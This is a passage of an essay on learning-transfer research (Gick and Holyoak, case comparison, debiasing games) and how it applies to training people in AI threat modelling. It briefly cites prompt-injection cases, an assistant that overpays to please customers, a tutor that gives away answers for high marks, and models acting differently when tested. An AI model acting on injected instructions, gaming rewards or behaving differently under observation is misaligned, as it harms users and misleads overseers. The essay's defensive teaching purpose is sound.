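People can know a solution and still fail to notice that it fits the problem in front of them. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once.

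According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10 per cent of people solved the problem without the story, and about 30 per cent solved it after reading the story. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, roughly another 50 per cent succeeded. *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, an open textbook chapter, puts the total after the hint at 75 to 92 per cent. Most people could evidently use the general's plan once they thought of it. Some of the 30 per cent may also have guessed that the story and the problem were connected because the experimenter gave them one after the other.

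Threat modelling courses often give this kind of hint by accident. A learner who has just had a lesson on prompt injection knows what to look for when given a description of an assistant that reads emails from strangers. At work, nobody says which lesson applies. An exercise on the same afternoon as the lesson is therefore closer to the test with a hint, where 80 per cent succeed, than to the test without one, where 30 per cent do.

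In later experiments, reported in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to help people notice the connection for themselves. Asking people to summarise the story, telling them the principle or adding a diagram did little. Giving them two stories with the same solution and asking what the two had in common worked better. The second story could be about firefighters, for example.

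Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people who had written down the important parts of the stories' shared solution, such as several weak forces meeting at one point, were more likely to solve the tumour problem, with or without a hint. This doesn't prove that writing a good description caused the success, since able people may be better at both describing and solving. People also usually tried the new problem straight after the stories, and Spencer and Weisberg (1986) found no sign of transfer when a delay or a change of setting came in between.

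### Comparing two cases

Negotiation is closer to threat modelling than the tumour problem is, because negotiators have to work out what another person wants and may do. Beginners tend to split every disputed point, even though both sides might do better if each won the points it cared about more.

Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiation strategies to beginners in three experiments. People who compared two cases were much more likely to use the strategy later than people who studied the same cases separately. More help with the comparison also led to more transfer in a face-to-face negotiation. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003) found the same advantage for teams. Teams that analysed the cases one at a time did no better than untrained teams.

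That last result should worry anyone who teaches with a series of case studies. The teams had read and discussed both cases, and would probably have said they learned something from each. But the test was another negotiation, so these experiments show transfer to new subjects within one skill, not that comparing negotiations would help someone find flaws in software.

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) found an average effect size of 0.50 for comparing cases across many subjects (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). Learners gained more when the teacher asked them to look for similarities and stated the principle only after the comparison. They also did better when the test came immediately, which suggests that some of the benefit fades. Gains were larger for perceptual material, such as pictures, but threat models are mostly not perceptual.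 Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to get people to recall a useful example in a new situation, and describe the research on whether self-explanation does this as inconsistent.

In a threat modelling course, the two cases should come from AI systems that look different but fail in the same way. The trainer could pair the refund assistant with a coding assistant that reads instructions hidden in a stranger's file and runs them. Learners would write down what the two have in common before the trainer offers a summary such as "Text from a stranger reaches a tool that can take actions". If both cases involved shops, learners might think the lesson applied only to shops.

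One pair isn't enough, because it teaches only one pattern. A second pair could be the assistant that overpays to please customers and a tutoring system that gives away the answers because its developer rewards high marks. A third could match double payments with a calendar assistant that books the same room twice. The final exercise, some weeks later, should present a new system without mentioning the earlier cases.

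### Training against biases as a test of transfer

Few researchers have tested transfer after a delay and without a hint. Some of the best attempts come from studies of training to reduce cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. In theory, someone who learns to look for evidence against a favourite idea could do so on any subject.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, randomly assigned people to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a video for about 30 minutes. Each covered three biases. In the first experiment, players searched for a missing neighbour, and the game told them after each level how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems. The video explained the biases and how to avoid them, but had no practice or personal feedback. Both reduced people's scores on tests of bias:

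| Training | Experiment 1: straight after | Two months later | Experiment 2: straight after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 46% less bias | 35% | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% less bias | 20% | 26% | 19% |

The video's viewers were better than the players at recognising and naming biases immediately afterwards, although the players usually showed less bias themselves. People can evidently use a skill without mastering its vocabulary, as the New York employees did with Center of Gravity. The game also took twice as long as the video, so practice and feedback may not explain all of its advantage.

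The first game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the researchers also tested them on three forms it hadn't covered. Players improved on both sets. Two months later, their improvement was larger on the untaught forms, with an effect size of 0.65 against 0.24 on the taught ones. This could be transfer, but the pattern is strange if the lessons caused the improvement. Part of the gain could come from taking similar tests three times, since the study had no untrained group for comparison.

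*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) used a much harder test. Business students in Paris played the same game, and some later worked on a case about motor racing in an ordinary class, without being told that it was connected to the game. They had to decide whether to race or withdraw, and the payoffs seemed to favour racing. Only someone who compared two graphs would see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather.

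Of the students who had already played the game, 58.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of those who hadn't. That is a reduction of about 19 per cent ((72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2), the figure the Association for Psychological Science now gives in its abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. An early version of the abstract gave 29 per cent. The effect was about as large in students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier as in those who had trained within the previous 11 days.

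Students had picked their own training sessions, so the more careful ones may have signed up early. To check this, Sellier and colleagues compared students who trained just before the case with those who trained just after it, who should be very similar. Among students who trained within a day of the case, the gap was even wider, at 50.0 against 85.7 per cent, though there were only 50 of them.

It's less clear what the trained students had learned. They gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but they did not clearly give more arguments against it, and they were no more likely to discuss the temperature. Withdrawing was both the correct choice and the cautious one, so a game that only made people more cautious would have produced the same choice. The researchers tried to rule that out by controlling for students' confidence in their decisions, but confidence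 is a poor measure of caution. If threat modellers responded in the same way, training might make them less attached to their first idea without helping them think of another.

### How similar was the test to the training?

Most other studies of bias training used easier tests. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, screened 52 articles and found only 12 that measured bias at least two weeks after training. Only one of the 12 tested transfer by their definition, which required measuring people's behaviour in a different, realistic setting without their knowledge. They concluded that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018) also names transfer to real settings as a main challenge in medicine.

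Professionals can also improve on the easier tests. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave about 40 minutes of training to analysts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to master's students. Confirmation bias fell in both groups. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and participants took the second test immediately after the training, with questions much like those on the first. After the training, the analysts still thought they were less biased than the average person, and participants' ratings of their own bias were unrelated to their scores.

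The training may still work, but these objections mean that an organisation shouldn't rely on an hour-long game to make its staff question their assumptions about an unfamiliar AI system. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2025) distinguishes training people from changing how their choices are presented. A template with compulsory fields changes how choices are presented, and staff don't have to remember a lesson for it to work.

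### How threat modelling for AI differs from other tasks

Transfer also matters when trainers borrow research from other professions. A way of teaching that works in medicine or auditing may depend on some feature of the work that AI threat modelling lacks. These are the typical differences:

| Task | Is there an answer key? | How soon does feedback come? | Does an adversary adapt? | How fast does the system change? | Can it act differently under test? |
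|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student threat modelling | Partly: experts' reference list | When the teacher marks the work | No, attackers are imaginary | Not during the exercise | No |
| Medical diagnosis | Often, in the end | Hours to years | Rarely | Slowly | A little: nerves can raise blood pressure |
| Political forecasting | Yes, after the deadline | Weeks or months | Sometimes | Sometimes overnight | Rarely |
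| Financial audit | Yes in training cases, partly in real ones | Quickly in class; years or never for a hidden fraud | Yes, a fraudster can hide evidence | Slowly | Yes, managers can prepare for the auditors |
| Spotting construction hazards | Partly: an experienced inspector's list | At once for a visible hazard; accidents are rare | No | Daily, but the dangers stay similar | Yes, workers may take more care when watched |
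| AI threat modelling | No complete one | Minutes for a test; perhaps never for a missed threat | Often | Within days or weeks | Yes, a model may respond differently to an obvious test |

Applying the classroom studies to AI systems takes the fewest extra assumptions. The students at Leuven missed most of the threats in their catalogue, and people analysing AI systems will probably miss at least as many, since their catalogues are newer and less complete. The value of STRIDE would carry over only if most AI threats belonged to a particular component or data flow, and the threat from the overpaying assistant doesn't.

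Guided reflection has had mixed results in medicine. It should help threat modellers if their mistakes come from haste, but that assumption is less reliable for AI, because an analyst may never have seen a similar system and so have nothing relevant to recall.

Some of the forecasters had training in base rates. This should help people predict whether a test will succeed, but only if past systems resemble the new one. If older assistants paid 30 per cent of invalid claims, a forecaster might start from that rate, but a new model or a changed payment rule could make it useless.

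The most promising method to borrow helped junior auditors by teaching them to generate explanations first and eliminate them afterwards. Auditors, like red-teamers, may face someone hiding the answer. But the method would have to work for threat modelers, who need a whole list of threats and have no unusual figure in the accounts to start from.

Construction supervisors, like the people in the fault-tree experiments, will probably underestimate what a hazard list leaves out. Prompts such as "height", "electricity" and "moving vehicles" can help on any building site because these hazards recur across projects. A similar list for AI would help only if its categories stayed useful from one generation of systems to the next.

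Even though the Farsight trial was about AI, a trainer who relies on it would have to assume that the gain lasts beyond one session and carries over from features that handle text to systems that take actions.

Among the older professions, auditing helps most with systems that act differently under test. Auditors can count stock without warning, so managers have no time to move it. Similarly, a red team could send the refund assistant test messages that look like ordinary customers' emails, mixed with real ones, in a copy of the assistant that can't pay anyone. The team should also add a line to the assumptions field: "The assistant treats our messages as it would treat a customer's." Software security exercises rarely give learners a reason to record this assumption.

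### A general skill or knowledge of the system

Some people think anyone can learn a general adversarial way of thinking and apply it to any new system. The army course at Fort Leavenworth, which taught officers to challenge assumptions on any subject, relied on a similar idea. Others think success depends mostly on knowing the particular system, in which case an employer should recruit people who know the subject, as OpenAI does. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a similar split among researchers, where some find transfer very rare and others see it everywhere.

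Some evidence supports a general skill. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that courses in statistics, and graduate training in psychology or medicine, lead people to use statistical reasoning on everyday problems. The national risk analysts showed less confirmation bias than students even on questions unrelated to national risk, which surprised the researchers. The difference remained after they accounted for age, education and work experience. But the analysts were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so the difference may simply reflect governments hiring careful thinkers.

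Detterman (1993) argues instead that people seldom transfer what they learn from one situation to another. He notes that universities are full of professors trying to make one significant transfer. Experts' habits often stay within their subject. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge, and that philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics.

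Threat modelling also requires knowledge of the particular system, which supports the sceptics. A very suspicious person who has been told to "think like an attacker" can't describe how a customer gets paid twice without knowing that the shop updates its refund record only overnight. A shop assistant with no training might mention the overnight update within minutes.

The sceptics are probably right about the fields that describe how a threat would happen (access, path and existing safeguards). General habits, such as asking who else could be harmed or what result would count against the threat, are more likely to carry over in the rest of the template. These questions make sense for any system, although an analyst still needs to know the system to answer them.

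Patterns such as "A stranger's words reach a tool that can act" are specific enough to suggest an attack path but apply to many AI systems. Comparing cases seems a good way to teach them. They may also stay useful longer than knowledge of one model, which can be out of date within months. Someone who knows the pattern still has to find out which tools a new system has, so a course should include practice in questioning the people who built the system.

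A trainer could test whether threat modelling depends mainly on knowledge of the system being analysed. One group would spend two hours on general adversarial thinking, a second on patterns from several AI systems, and a third on how one system works. All three groups would then analyse that system and an unfamiliar one. If knowledge of the system matters most, the third group should do best on the system it studied and have little advantage on the other.
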